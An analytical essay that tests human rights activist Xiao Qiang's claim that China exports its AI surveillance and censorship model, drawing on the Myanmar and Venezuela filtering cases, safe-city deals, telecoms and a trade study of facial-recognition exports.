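# Xiao Qiang on the Export of China's AI Surveillance Model

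## Who Xiao Qiang is and what he argues

Xiao Qiang is a Chinese-born human rights activist and a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has documented internet censorship in China for more than twenty years. He argues that China's party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) is spreading its methods of surveillance and censorship to other governments, largely through Chinese technology firms, and that this endangers democracy outside China. A government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and steer its population is usually called digital authoritarianism. Some American politicians call this techno-authoritarianism.

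Xiao trained as a theoretical physicist. He left China in 1986 for a doctoral programme in astrophysics at the University of Notre Dame, and became a full-time activist after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. From 1991 to 2002 he ran Human Rights in China, an NGO in New York, and in 2001 he won a MacArthur Fellowship. In 2003 he founded China Digital Times, a bilingual website that archives and translates material that Chinese censors delete. He also teaches at Berkeley's School of Information and, according to China Books Review's *Xiao Qiang*, directs its Counter-Power Lab, which works on digital rights and internet freedom. In *Digital tools give repressive governments the upper hand*, a joint interview for the German foundation Körber-Stiftung, he describes himself as an exile fighting for greater freedom in China and elsewhere.

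US government money pays for part of this work. China Digital Times receives grants from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), which supports democracy groups abroad and says it draws 95% of its funding directly from Congress. In early 2025 Elon Musk's cost-cutting team blocked the endowment's payments. Xiao said the freeze had forced cuts in pay and hours and put the site's work at risk, according to DW's Chinese-language report *马斯克政府效率部切断资金 多个聚焦中国人权NGO受影响* (2025). The same year the endowment gave the site its annual Democracy Award, and NED's *China Digital Times* (2025) includes Xiao's acceptance remarks. Public money also supports his technical work. At the hearing published as House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Great Firewall and the CPP's Export of Its Techno-Authoritarian Surveillance State* (2024), Nat Kretchun of the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that Congress finances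 to develop anti-censorship software, mentioned tools that the fund supports and that Xiao and others have built. The third witness, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, chairs the fund's board. All three witnesses therefore had some tie to the fund, and all three wanted more resources for the kind of work it does.

Chinese state media regularly attack this funding. CGTN's *The sneaky NED* (2026) accuses the endowment of political interference abroad and of stretching its arguments to save its budget. ChinaFile's *To Ensure a More Sustainable Future* raises a friendlier objection, urging human rights groups working on China to move away from US government money after the 2025 cuts did so much damage. Neither objection makes Xiao wrong, but both are reasons to check where his numbers come from. His export figures come mostly from other researchers.

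### The system at home

Only part of China's domestic apparatus matters for the export argument. The best-known part is the Great Firewall, the system that filters internet traffic between China and the rest of the world. People also use the name loosely for Chinese online censorship as a whole, and Xiao uses both senses. In his testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, he started with the narrow one, a gateway of hardware and software officially named the State Data Cross-Border Security Gateway. He then argued that the rest depends on it, because without the gateway the Chinese public could find abroad whatever the censors had removed at home. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Xiao reported that his lab had identified 1,382 blocked sites, including YouTube, Google and Facebook.

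The official justification is cyber sovereignty (or internet sovereignty), the doctrine that each state may set and enforce its own rules for the internet on its territory. Xiao (2023), in *China's Role in Global Digital Repression*, treats the doctrine as cover for censorship, surveillance and local control of data. He also argues that by shutting out Google, Twitter and Facebook, the party-state gave Baidu, Tencent and other domestic firms an unfair advantage. On that view, the firewall helps explain why China has technology companies big enough to sell to the world.

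Offline, the party-state relies on cameras. Xiao's 2019 essay describes two national programmes, Skynet and Sharp Eyes. Skynet began in 2005. Sharp Eyes followed in 2015 and aimed to link cameras across the country, add facial recognition and cover "100 percent" of certain kinds of public space by 2020. Xiao writes that China had 176 million cameras in 2017 and planned to have 626 million by the end of the decade. It seems to have fallen short, since Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited an estimate of 500 million at the 2024 hearing. Surveillance is harshest in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, where official guidelines from 2017 required the collection of DNA from every resident aged 12 to 65.

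The data laws matter more for exports, because a foreign buyer deals with a company. China's cybersecurity law, which took effect in June 2017, requires internet firms to monitor their networks, censor prohibited content, register users under their real names and give information to state investigators on request. Operators of critical infrastructure must also keep personal data on servers inside China. Xiao objects that China has no independent rule of law and no checks on government power, so a firm that receives such a request has no independent body to appeal to. Regulators also pressure companies informally. They summoned internet firms to 2,003 warning meetings in 2017, up from 678 the year before.

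### From a prospect to a blueprint

Xiao's 2019 essay gives three reasons to be vigilant about the global growth of Chinese technology companies. The export of surveillance to other governments is the last of these and gets a single sentence. The first reason is censorship abroad, since people who keep using WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, outside China still meet its content restrictions. The second is data collection. Xiao cites surveillance mechanisms that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in Chinese social media platforms, and a reported 2017 Indian order telling members of the armed services to avoid 42 apps. The third is "the prospect that the Chinese government will export" its censorship and surveillance technologies and its social credit system to other authoritarian governments, though Xiao names none that had bought any of it. The social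 credit system is a plan to rate the conduct of every citizen.

The essay has much more on the "China model", a phrase Xiao takes from Xi Jinping, who began promoting a China model of "social governance" in 2016. Xiao calls it "nothing but a more appealing term for a comprehensive system of state repression", one that combines the latest digital technology with limited economic openness. His evidence for the model's influence is almost all about American companies. The heads of Apple and Google attended a Chinese state internet conference in Wuzhen in December 2017. Apple removed more than six hundred VPN apps (tools for getting round the firewall) from its Chinese store that year. Facebook and Google worked on censored products, hoping to enter the Chinese market. These are examples of foreign firms complying with Chinese rules to reach Chinese customers, which is quite different from a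 Chinese firm selling a monitoring system to a foreign police force.

Over the next few years he focused more on China's influence abroad. In January 2021 he discussed "China's Model of Digital Authoritarianism" in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2021). That April, in Forum 2000's *Digital authoritarianism in China undermines democratic values* (2021), he called the Chinese government "a sort of influential force in the world for the global authoritarianism". In May he gave a paper on the global impact of Chinese digital authoritarianism at the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's conference *Digital Activism and Authoritarian Adaptation in the Middle East* (2021). In the Körber-Stiftung interview, which is undated but comes from before a German election, he says that China exports these technologies to "some hundred countries". In the 2023 chapter he writes of at least 63 countries.

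Those figures don't establish a trend. Xiao gives no source for the hundred. The 63 comes from a 2019 study by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, and the "over 80 countries" that people sometimes attach to the 2024 hearing is Cooper's figure. If Chinese firms were already supplying 63 countries in 2019, exports were well under way when Xiao was still calling them a prospect, and some of the growth in his claim comes from him catching up with other people's research.

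By July 2024 Xiao was describing the export of China's surveillance model as a fact rather than a prospect, with Venezuela and Myanmar as examples. That month he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the party was giving the world "a blueprint for establishing a digital totalitarian state". Near the end of the 2019 essay, he had used the phrase "digital totalitarian state", borrowed from *The Economist*, to describe what China itself might become.

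Xiao, like many others, tends to conflate copying China's blueprint with buying its equipment. But a government can copy China's real-name registration rules without buying any cameras, and a city can buy Chinese cameras without adopting any Chinese rules. In *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz (2021) dispute what they identify as the prevailing explanation of China's influence over how other countries govern data, which is that China exports its values and system of government along with its equipment.

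### The argument in five steps

Xiao does not number his steps. Put in order, the argument of the 2023 chapter and the 2024 testimony runs like this:

1. China has built a working system of digital censorship and surveillance.
2. Technology firms that answer to the party-state carry it abroad.
3. The governments that buy it gain power over their own citizens.
4. China gains data and influence in the buying countries.
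5. Democracies grow weaker relative to autocracies.

Xiao's best-supported claim is the one about China itself, which rests on published laws, official plans, press investigations and his own lab's measurements. What makes the system work is less certain. Xiao considers the gateway central, and predicted to the committee that without it the People's Republic would eventually cease to exist. Kretchun's evidence at the same hearing casts some doubt on this. He cited a Stanford study in which researchers gave students in Beijing the means to get round the firewall. Few used it to reach the global internet unless the researchers added an incentive, though those who did reach it kept wanting more, which somewhat supports Xiao. Kretchun's explanation was that control now depends less on blocking foreign sites than on domestic platforms good enough that most people never look elsewhere. If he is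 right, the system is harder to export than Xiao implies, because a foreign government that buys a filter still can't easily buy a WeChat that its whole population already uses. Kretchun himself did not draw that conclusion, and said other governments were already adopting the same strategies.

Xiao has good evidence that Chinese technology firms operate abroad, but weaker evidence that the party-state sends them. In the 2023 chapter, he describes their expansion as part of the Digital Silk Road, the part of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme that covers telecoms, data and surveillance, and puts the loans and investments at more than $17 billion. He takes his project counts from an Australian Strategic Policy Institute database of twelve large Chinese technology companies: 75 "smart city" or public safety projects, 52 5G initiatives in 34 countries, 56 submarine cables and 202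 data centres. Most of these are ordinary telecoms infrastructure. Only the 75 city projects appear to be surveillance, and even "smart city" is a loose label.

Xiao notes that over 70% of private enterprises in China have party organisations inside them. These give officials a way into a company, but their presence does not show that officials directed a particular sale in Africa or Latin America. Xiao himself writes only that the firms' commercial interests often align with Chinese diplomatic goals. Other scholars differ on how tightly the party controls companies. The German think tank MERICS argues in *The CCP in 2021* (2021) that the party has successfully co-opted and disciplined the big internet platforms. Political scientists Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, whose book Tech Policy Press covers in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, describe Tencent and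 Alibaba as partners that the state has come to need, and say ordinary users push back on both the state and the companies. Both accounts are compatible with firms being unable to refuse Beijing's requests, but they differ on how often Beijing needs to make them, which is the main question for exports.

Xiao's argument depends most on the claim that buyers gain power over their citizens, which he mostly asserts without evidence. In 2024 he offered two cases, Venezuela and Myanmar, and linked both to one company through its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, whom he calls the father of the Great Firewall. He may have the wrong company for Myanmar. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* draws on a Myanmar network planning document from Geedge, a firm that Fang co-founded. Beyond those cases, Xiao writes that technology gives illiberal governments the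 means to monitor people, but he does not compare any country before and after it bought a Chinese system. At the hearing, Cooper, not Xiao, discussed "safe cities", the packages of cameras and software that Chinese firms sell to police, and Krishnamoorthi brought up Chinese cameras in Myanmar.

Xiao shows that China could gain data through its technology exports and infers that it does. His example before the House Select Committee on the CCP was ZTE, a telecoms company that by his account operates in over 50 countries and could collect and control data from the networks it builds. He did not describe a case in which it had. The 2019 essay comes closer with the Citizen Lab findings and the Indian order. It also cites a German accusation that China harvested officials' personal details through LinkedIn, but because LinkedIn is American, the episode is evidence that Beijing wants such data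 and has no bearing on whether Chinese exports supply it. That motive is a common assumption in Washington. The opening remarks in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026) describe Chinese leaders as treating data as a driver of growth and a tool for shaping information flows worldwide.

Xiao's claim that China's digital repression puts democracies at a disadvantage is the least developed part of his argument. He writes in 2023 that this repression "is reshaping the balance of power between democracies and autocracies", but he offers no measure of that balance. He relies instead on an account of China's work in international bodies, above all "New IP", a plan for redesigning the internet's core technology. Huawei, two state-run telecoms companies and a Chinese ministry put the plan to the International Telecommunication Union, the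 UN agency for telecoms standards. Xiao argues that the design would give states far greater control over internet services. He dates the proposal to 2021, though the *Financial Times* article he cites for it appeared in March 2020, and he does not say whether anyone adopted it.

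## How the systems reach other governments

Chinese firms sell foreign governments internet filters, police camera systems, and phone and data networks. These products differ in what data they collect and how much the Chinese supplier can see after the sale. Xiao knows most about filters, and both export cases in his 2024 opening statement to the House Select Committee on the CCP involved them.

### Network filtering

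Data crosses the internet in small packets. Each packet has a header, which gives the addresses of the sender and recipient, and a payload, which holds a piece of the web page, message or call. An ordinary router reads the header and passes the packet on. Deep packet inspection also examines the payload and the pattern of the traffic to identify, log or block it. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so the payload is usually unreadable. But an operator can still tell which server a user connects to, when, and how much data moves, and can often work out from this which app the user is using.

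A VPN gets round simple blocking by sending all of a user's traffic through one encrypted connection to a server, usually abroad. The operator can no longer tell that the user is reading a banned newspaper, so it has to find and block the VPN itself. The easiest way is to block the known addresses of commercial VPN servers. Inspection equipment can also recognise the distinctive way VPN software opens a connection. Xiao told the committee that the Great Firewall also uses active probing, in which it contacts a suspicious server to see whether it responds like a VPN.

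Xiao's first case was Venezuela. In November 2020 the United States sanctioned the China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC), a state-owned defence electronics firm. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions CEIEC*, the company had supported the Maduro government's "malicious cyber efforts" since 2017. It supplied software, training and technical experts, including to CANTV, the state telecoms company that controls 70% of Venezuela's internet service. The Treasury called the package a "commercialized version" of the Great Firewall, and Xiao described it similarly.

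The Treasury also said that CANTV frequently blocked independent newspapers and restricted social media on the day of a leadership vote in the National Assembly in January 2020. In February 2019, it redirected visitors from an opposition website for aid volunteers to a fake site that collected their personal details. CANTV did this by tampering with the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. An internet provider can do that on its own servers without a Chinese filter. The Treasury did not specify which of these acts depended on CEIEC's equipment. Beijing called the sanctions a "pure pretext to suppress the relevant Venezuelan and Chinese companies", according to a wire story carried by SpaceWar.

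Xiao's second case was Myanmar, where the military seized power in February 2021. Human Rights Myanmar's *The Great Firewall of Myanmar* reports that the junta switched on a new filter on 30 May 2024 and many VPN apps stopped working immediately. Xiao told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the supplier was "the same company that the U.S. just sanctioned", meaning CEIEC.

He was wrong about the company. A month before the hearing, Justice For Myanmar, a covert group of activists opposed to the junta, published *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship* (2024). Drawing on leaked planning documents, the report identified the filter's two main products as the work of Geedge Networks, a private Chinese firm set up in 2018. It linked CEIEC to a separate proposed system for tracking people's location. Radio Free Asia's *Activists accuse 2 Chinese companies of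 helping junta control the internet* (2024) had also reported the distinction.

Xiao confused two suppliers, Geedge and CEIEC. The mistake is understandable because both have ties to Fang Binxing, the "father of the Great Firewall". Fang is Geedge's co-founder and chief scientist. Xiao called him the chief scientist of CEIEC, but Justice For Myanmar lists him as chief scientist of China Electronics Corporation, CEIEC's parent company.

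Whether a company is state-owned or private matters to Xiao's larger argument, because a sale by a state-owned company is closer to an act of the Chinese state. But Geedge is hardly independent of the state. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reports that, by Fang's own account, he and his partners founded the company in response to Beijing's "go global" policy, which encourages Chinese firms to invest overseas. This account reveals more about the state's role than the party branches inside private firms that Xiao cites in his 2023 chapter, although the policy isn't an order to supply a junta.

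### What the Geedge files add

Outsiders know far more about Geedge than about CEIEC because around 100,000 of Geedge's internal documents were leaked. Reporters and rights groups, including Amnesty International and the Tor Project, spent almost a year going through them, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The files cover contracts, source code, network diagrams and the company's system for tracking technical problems.

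Justice For Myanmar used these files to reconstruct the installation in some detail. Geedge first installed and piloted its system in Myanmar between June and November 2022. Its technicians inspected server rooms, trained staff at the junta's National Cyber Security Center and showed them how to block Nord VPN and Proton VPN, limit YouTube and control voice calls on Viber. According to the files, the equipment sits in 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet providers and gateways. Two command centres, in Yangon and the capital Naypyidaw, gather the data and let officials set blocking rules for the whole country.

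The main product, Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects and blocks traffic. A second product, Cyber Narrator, analyses traffic, flags individual VPN use and helps staff search for the addresses of hidden proxy servers. Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging app Signal. The system can also follow one person's traffic and match it to the mobile phone cell they are using, so officials can locate them in real time.

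Geedge advertises that its gateway can also decrypt web traffic. In general, equipment in the middle of a connection can do this only if the user's device accepts a substitute security certificate, so the junta probably can't read every encrypted message. Where decryption fails, the system still records metadata, such as who connected to what and when. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* cites as many as 81 million simultaneous connections monitored in Myanmar. That is more than the country's 33.4 million internet users because one phone opens many connections at once.

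Geedge closely monitors the system after the sale. Its terms included three years of monthly updates and visiting technicians, followed by a paid support package with two engineers on site. Geedge's files held logs and network diagrams from Myanmar. These are good evidence that the company had access to the system and some of its records, but they do not establish that it passed Myanmar internet users' data to the Chinese authorities.

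The Jamestown Foundation lists Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan alongside Myanmar as buyers named in the files, and Georgetown Security Studies Review adds a fifth, unnamed country in the Belt and Road programme. Venezuela is not among the named customers. In Pakistan the Geedge equipment works with the remnants of older monitoring systems, so a government can add it to the systems it already has.

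More recent research supports Xiao's basic point better than any evidence he had in 2024. Journalists and officials had long described these products as versions of the Great Firewall, but it was unclear how literally to take this. *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, August 2026) reports that American academics found the Chinese government uses Geedge's Tiangou Secure Gateway as one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems. At least in Geedge's case, then, foreign governments are buying part of what China uses at home.

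### Safe cities

Safe cities monitor people in public places. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, describes them as platforms that combine data from sources such as surveillance cameras, facial and number-plate recognition, criminal records and other government databases, and send it to one or more police command centres.

If a man wanted by the police walks past a camera at a bus station, the camera sends video of him over the city's network to a server. Software picks out his face and converts it into numbers describing its features. It then compares these with the numbers for faces in a database, such as police photographs, and scores how similar they are. If a score passes a threshold, an alert appears at the command centre with a possible name and the camera's location. An officer checks the picture, may look up the man's record and car,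 and sends the nearest patrol. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also leads patrols to stop more of the wrong people. The system would work the same way if the database photograph were of an opposition organiser.

"Safe Philippines" is a well-documented example of how such a system is sold. China and the Philippines agreed to the project in November 2018, during a state visit by Xi Jinping. The Philippine interior department was to work with Huawei and a Chinese construction company on 12,000 cameras and a command centre linking the police, the 911 emergency line, and the fire and prison agencies. Greitens gives the price as 20.31 billion pesos, close to $400 million, of which the Chinese state bank China Eximbank was to lend 19.11 billion, about 94%. The total comes to roughly $33,000 per camera, so much of the money was presumably for the network, software and command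 centre. The system was meant to cut crime by 15% and improve police response times by 25%. As of April 2020, it was due to be fully running by 2022.

Philippine legislators objected that Chinese law could oblige Huawei to hand over data. The interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage the project and all of its data. Malta had a similar argument over a Huawei project, whose director promised that the company would have no direct access to the equipment, even for technical support. If officials keep such promises, the supplier may see very little. But Greitens found no systematic public information on how many safe-city contracts include these protections. She adds that if a Chinese company has user data, China's 2017 National Intelligence Law makes it available to the Chinese government.

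Cooper, not Xiao, discussed safe cities at the 2024 hearing. Cooper named Marseille, France, as a surprising buyer but did not identify the supplier or say what the city had bought. He told the House Select Committee on the CCP that leaders in many places "simply do not understand what they are getting". That may be true of some, but the Philippine and Maltese disputes were about the risks he had in mind, and both arose well before the hearing.

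Huawei is the largest supplier of these platforms worldwide, according to Greitens. The camera makers Hikvision and Dahua often take part, as do ZTE and CEIEC. Each firm's market share is hard to estimate reliably because one project can have several suppliers and some cities mix Chinese and Western technology. When Greitens was writing, nobody had systematic data on which company provided which layer.

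### Telecoms networks

Telecoms equipment reaches the most people and is the hardest to classify as surveillance. A supplier such as ZTE or Huawei may install fibre-optic cables, mobile masts and the central equipment that connects calls and keeps track of subscribers. To work, a mobile network has to track roughly where each phone is and whom it is calling. Networks usually have an interface that lets the police intercept calls, whoever made the equipment.

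A government can get data from a network that has no Chinese operator. The Norwegian company Telenor ran a mobile network in Myanmar at the time of the coup. It handed the junta traffic data on 1,300 customers or blocked their phones, according to leaked documents published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and described by Justice For Myanmar. Chinese equipment might also give Beijing access.

Xiao discussed ZTE before the House Select Committee on the CCP, naming Turkey, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Laos among the company's 50 or more markets. He said countries that rely on Chinese digital infrastructure expose themselves to "not only espionage but even further manipulation and control". Both are technically plausible, though Xiao gave no example. A supplier that maintains a network remotely may be able to copy traffic, and one that controls the central equipment could redirect traffic or cut it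 off.

In early 2020, American officials asserted that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces meant for the police, which Huawei denied. Greitens noted that the US government had not released information on whether, or how often, it had seen this happen.

The best-known report of data reaching China concerns the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which the Chinese government paid for. *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (Scharre, 2023) cites a 2018 *Le Monde* investigation, which reported that data went from the building to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. A later sweep found microphones in the walls and under desks. China denied the report. If the report is accurate, it is strong evidence that Beijing will exploit a building it has financed, but the case did not involve a national phone network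 and is not evidence about ZTE.

Scharre also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The technicians reportedly had access to particular people's communications and used it on the governments' behalf. Xiao warned the committee about data going to Beijing, but neither this case nor the Geedge contracts involve that.

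### Loans, low prices and training

Xiao says little about how sales come about. In the Philippine case, the loan from a Chinese state bank meant that the government had to pay only about 6% of the price upfront, and the bank was in effect financing an order for Chinese companies. Poorer countries can sometimes pay in natural resources, according to a report covered in *China's AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns* by USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency. The report also mentions free trials and subsidies that keep prices low.

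Cooper likewise told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese systems are cheap because the state subsidises them and the party wants them to spread. He gave no price comparison. He also said that China delivers only about a tenth of what it promises under the Belt and Road, and that the programme has come to focus on digital projects as its funding has shrunk. Buyers also have their own motives, and Huawei tailors its marketing to them. Greitens found that the marketing emphasises extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe.

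Training helps the systems spread because officers and officials get to know the equipment and the people who sell it. Scharre cites a Freedom House count of more than thirty countries that had sent representatives to Chinese sessions on cyberspace and information policy, including a two-week seminar in 2017. Zimbabwe sent officials to such seminars, and in 2018 it signed a partnership with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a national facial recognition system. We can't tell from this whether the seminars led to the deal, because a government already interested in surveillance would probably want both.

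China has signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, according to research listed with the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025). The centre, at the University of Texas, has also documented Chinese construction of police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan. These agreements and facilities can lead to sales of surveillance technology, but they are not themselves exports of it.

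### Where "over 80 countries" comes from

Cooper told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the Chinese government had exported "censorship and surveillance technologies to over 80 countries" in the last decade. A year earlier, Scharre had told another congressional body that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology. He cited a paper that Greitens presented at Princeton in October 2019.

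Greitens and her team searched company, government and media reports in four languages for surveillance platforms used in policing and public security. They found that at least 80 countries had adopted one between 2008 and 2019. A city that had only bought Hikvision cameras did not count, but one project in one city was enough to put a whole country on the list. Projects stayed in the cumulative total even if the buyer later dropped them. Greitens did not count internet filters, so "censorship" is Cooper's addition. The figure also does not mean that the Chinese government made each sale.

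Other counts from the same period range widely. Greitens lists think-tank reports that discussed 18, 43 and 52 countries, while Huawei stated in its 2018 annual report that its safe-city systems were in over 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions. She suspected the true number was somewhere in between, since Huawei had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Huawei's number is also the closest to the "some hundred countries" that Xiao mentioned in his Körber-Stiftung interview.

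The 80-country figure is old, but people still cite it as current. About six years after Greitens's count ended, The Bureau wrote in its coverage of a November 2025 congressional report that Chinese-made surveillance systems "now operate in more than 80 countries".

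## Whether the exports make other countries less free

Counts such as the 80-country figure show which countries bought Chinese systems, but not what happened afterwards. Xiao's conclusion holds only if buyers become more repressive than they would otherwise have been, and democracy weakens as a result. A good test would follow similar countries over time, some that bought the systems and some that did not. Xiao has not attempted one, but four economists have come closer with a study of the world trade in facial-recognition AI.

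### Who buys from China

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues started with the sources behind Steven Feldstein's 2019 Carnegie study, from which Xiao took his figure of 63 countries. They checked 1,300 items and confirmed that 313 described actual deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm named there, and did the same for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

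A deal here is a publicly reported sale to a government or a private buyer, so secret sales are missing. The economists included private buyers because they often act as contractors for the state. The economists knew the price of only about 5% of deals, so a small installation can count as much as a national network.

They classified the buyers by Polity score, which rates political systems from -10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic). Countries scoring 7 or more counted as mature democracies, and the rest as "autocracies and weak democracies". The second group ranges from absolute monarchies to countries with competitive but flawed elections.

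In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) gave the share of each country's deals that went to this group. The last two rows below are the totals multiplied by those shares.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export deals | 250 | 215 |
| Share with autocracies and weak democracies | 44% | 24% |
| Deals with autocracies and weak democracies | about 110 | about 52 |
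| Deals with mature democracies | about 140 | about 163 |

Chinese firms made about twice as many sales to less democratic countries as American firms did, though most of their sales went to mature democracies.

The latest version drops both percentages and describes China's deals as "nearly equally split", but its country averages suggest a stronger tilt toward less democratic countries. Among the 100 largest economies, 52 autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each, and 48 mature democracies averaged 1.6. That is about 114 deals and 77 deals respectively, so about 60% went to the less democratic group. These add up to only 191 deals, but the paper's total for the same economies is 238, and the economists do not explain the gap. Both calculations give the less democratic countries roughly 110 deals, so the uncertainty is mostly about how many deals went to mature democracies.

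Raw shares can also mislead because autocracies tend to be poorer and buy less advanced technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, adjusting for the buyer's GDP and distance from China. China sells most of those other goods to democracies and autocracies at about the same rate. Relative to that benchmark, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. For American surveillance AI, the equivalent difference was close to zero. The Chinese estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42 points), but it suggests that Chinese surveillance AI particularly appeals to less democratic governments. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference.

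### Buying in years of unrest

The economists next asked when these governments buy. They used an event study, which compares the years before, during and after an event:

1. For each autocracy or weak democracy, they counted the year's unrest in GDELT, a database that automatically sorts events in the world's news.
2. They recorded whether the country made a Chinese surveillance AI deal that year.
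3. They removed each country's usual level of buying and the worldwide trend, so that a country that always buys a lot would not drive the result.
4. They compared the year of unrest with the two years on either side.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal for Chinese surveillance AI was 7 to 10 percentage points higher in the same year. There was no clear increase in the years before or after. The economists did not find this pattern in mature democracies, in purchases of American surveillance AI, or in Chinese exports of other advanced goods, but they did find something similar for Chinese arms.

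This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The 7-point estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the 10-point estimate only just is. The measure of unrest is loose, since it counts demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval alongside protests and violence. Annual data also can't show whether a deal signed in a year of protest came before or after the protests.

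Even taken at face value, the result is about unrest leading to purchases. Xiao needs purchases to lead to repression.

### Political change after the purchases

Beraja and colleagues compared the quality of elections in 2005–2007 with the quality around 2020, using an index that covers opposition candidates, media bias, violence and election monitors. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw bigger declines. An increase of one standard deviation in these imports was associated with a drop of 0.5 to 0.7 on the index, which is large because the index's standard deviation across such countries is only about 0.6.

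The economists suggest that the imports and the decline in elections "may be joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", and do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. For example, a president who plans to rig the next election might harass the opposition, buy weapons and order cameras in the same year, but he would have rigged the election even without the cameras.

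The paper's comparison with American technology supports this reading. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest saw declines of about the same size, though the estimates are noisier. If Chinese equipment were especially harmful, the declines should be smaller among buyers of American equipment.

They also looked at which countries became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 countries with above-median Chinese imports in times of unrest, 1 did, compared with 5 of the 23 with below-median imports. That is only six countries in total, and a split at least this uneven would turn up almost one time in five even if imports made no difference (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples).

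Three of the economists, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, were less cautious in a commentary, *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*. They wrote that China's integration with the developing world "appears to be doing precisely the opposite" of liberalising regimes. Their data are compatible with that claim, but equally compatible with governments becoming more repressive for their own reasons and buying surveillance technology as a result.

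### Uganda, Zambia and Ecuador

Individual cases, unlike trade data, can show a government using a supplier's help against a particular person. The best-known cases come from the 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation into Huawei in Africa, which Benjamin Weber summarises in *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024), a report for the International Republican Institute (IRI). According to his summary, Ugandan authorities asked for help cracking the encrypted communications of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, and Huawei provided it. In Zambia, the company helped officials get into the social media accounts of opposition media, in the name of fighting "fake news". Huawei denied the *Journal*'s account.

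If the reporting is right, the people targeted were plainly less free as a result. It is much harder to say that Uganda or Zambia as a whole became less free. Uganda's president had held power since 1986, long before Huawei's technicians were there to help him, and Zambia's opposition won the presidency in 2021. Skilled staff willing to do the work also seem to have been the decisive import, and a count of cameras or contracts would not include them.

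Ecuador is a better test of what happens to a system when the government changes. In 2011 President Rafael Correa bypassed public bidding to obtain ECU-911, a national camera network that China financed in exchange for oil. Huawei and CEIEC, the state-owned firm from the Venezuelan case, supplied it. Mario Pazmiño, a retired colonel and critic of Correa, says that secret police used to follow him and that a camera outside his home has replaced them, so by his account the camera let the state watch him with fewer people.

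Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, accused him of using the system in "perverse" ways to spy on opponents. Moreno's government opened an investigation and invited the *New York Times* to review the records. Yet even under a more democratic government, the capacity to spy remained and some of the spying apparently continued. Benjamin Weber notes that ECU-911 reportedly went on sharing footage with domestic intelligence during the investigation. In 2022, 27 civil society groups were still protesting about surveillance, including Hikvision cameras outside the headquarters of an Indigenous rights organisation.

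### Demand and intent

The obvious objection to Xiao is that repression may lead governments to buy the tools, since a government that wants to watch its opponents will look for ways to do it. The unrest results and Uganda's request for help both suggest this.

This weakens the claim that exports cause repression but doesn't refute it, because a government can want surveillance for years and be unable to afford it. In Kyrgyzstan, CEIEC supplied facial recognition for a police command centre free of charge. When cheap or free equipment makes surveillance possible, the buyer's motive only partly explains it. The trade study does not estimate how much surveillance these governments would have managed without Chinese prices, and that is the most important number here.

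Benjamin Weber and his fellow analysts concluded that China does not seem to have a single strategy for exporting repression through technology. In their case studies of Ecuador, Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia, they found that Beijing had not pushed any of the three governments to misuse the technology. Chinese state loans and grants financed surveillance exports, but the analysts found no sign that China preferred to finance these over other exports. Chinese training for foreign police also did not prioritize surveillance over subjects such as drugs and counterterrorism.

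This is more convincing because the analysts have little sympathy for Beijing. The National Endowment for Democracy, which also funds Xiao's China Digital Times, paid for the work, and much of the report is a warning about Chinese technology. The main criticism in it is that China's export control law is too permissive, with no provision to stop a company from selling to a buyer who will use the product for political repression.

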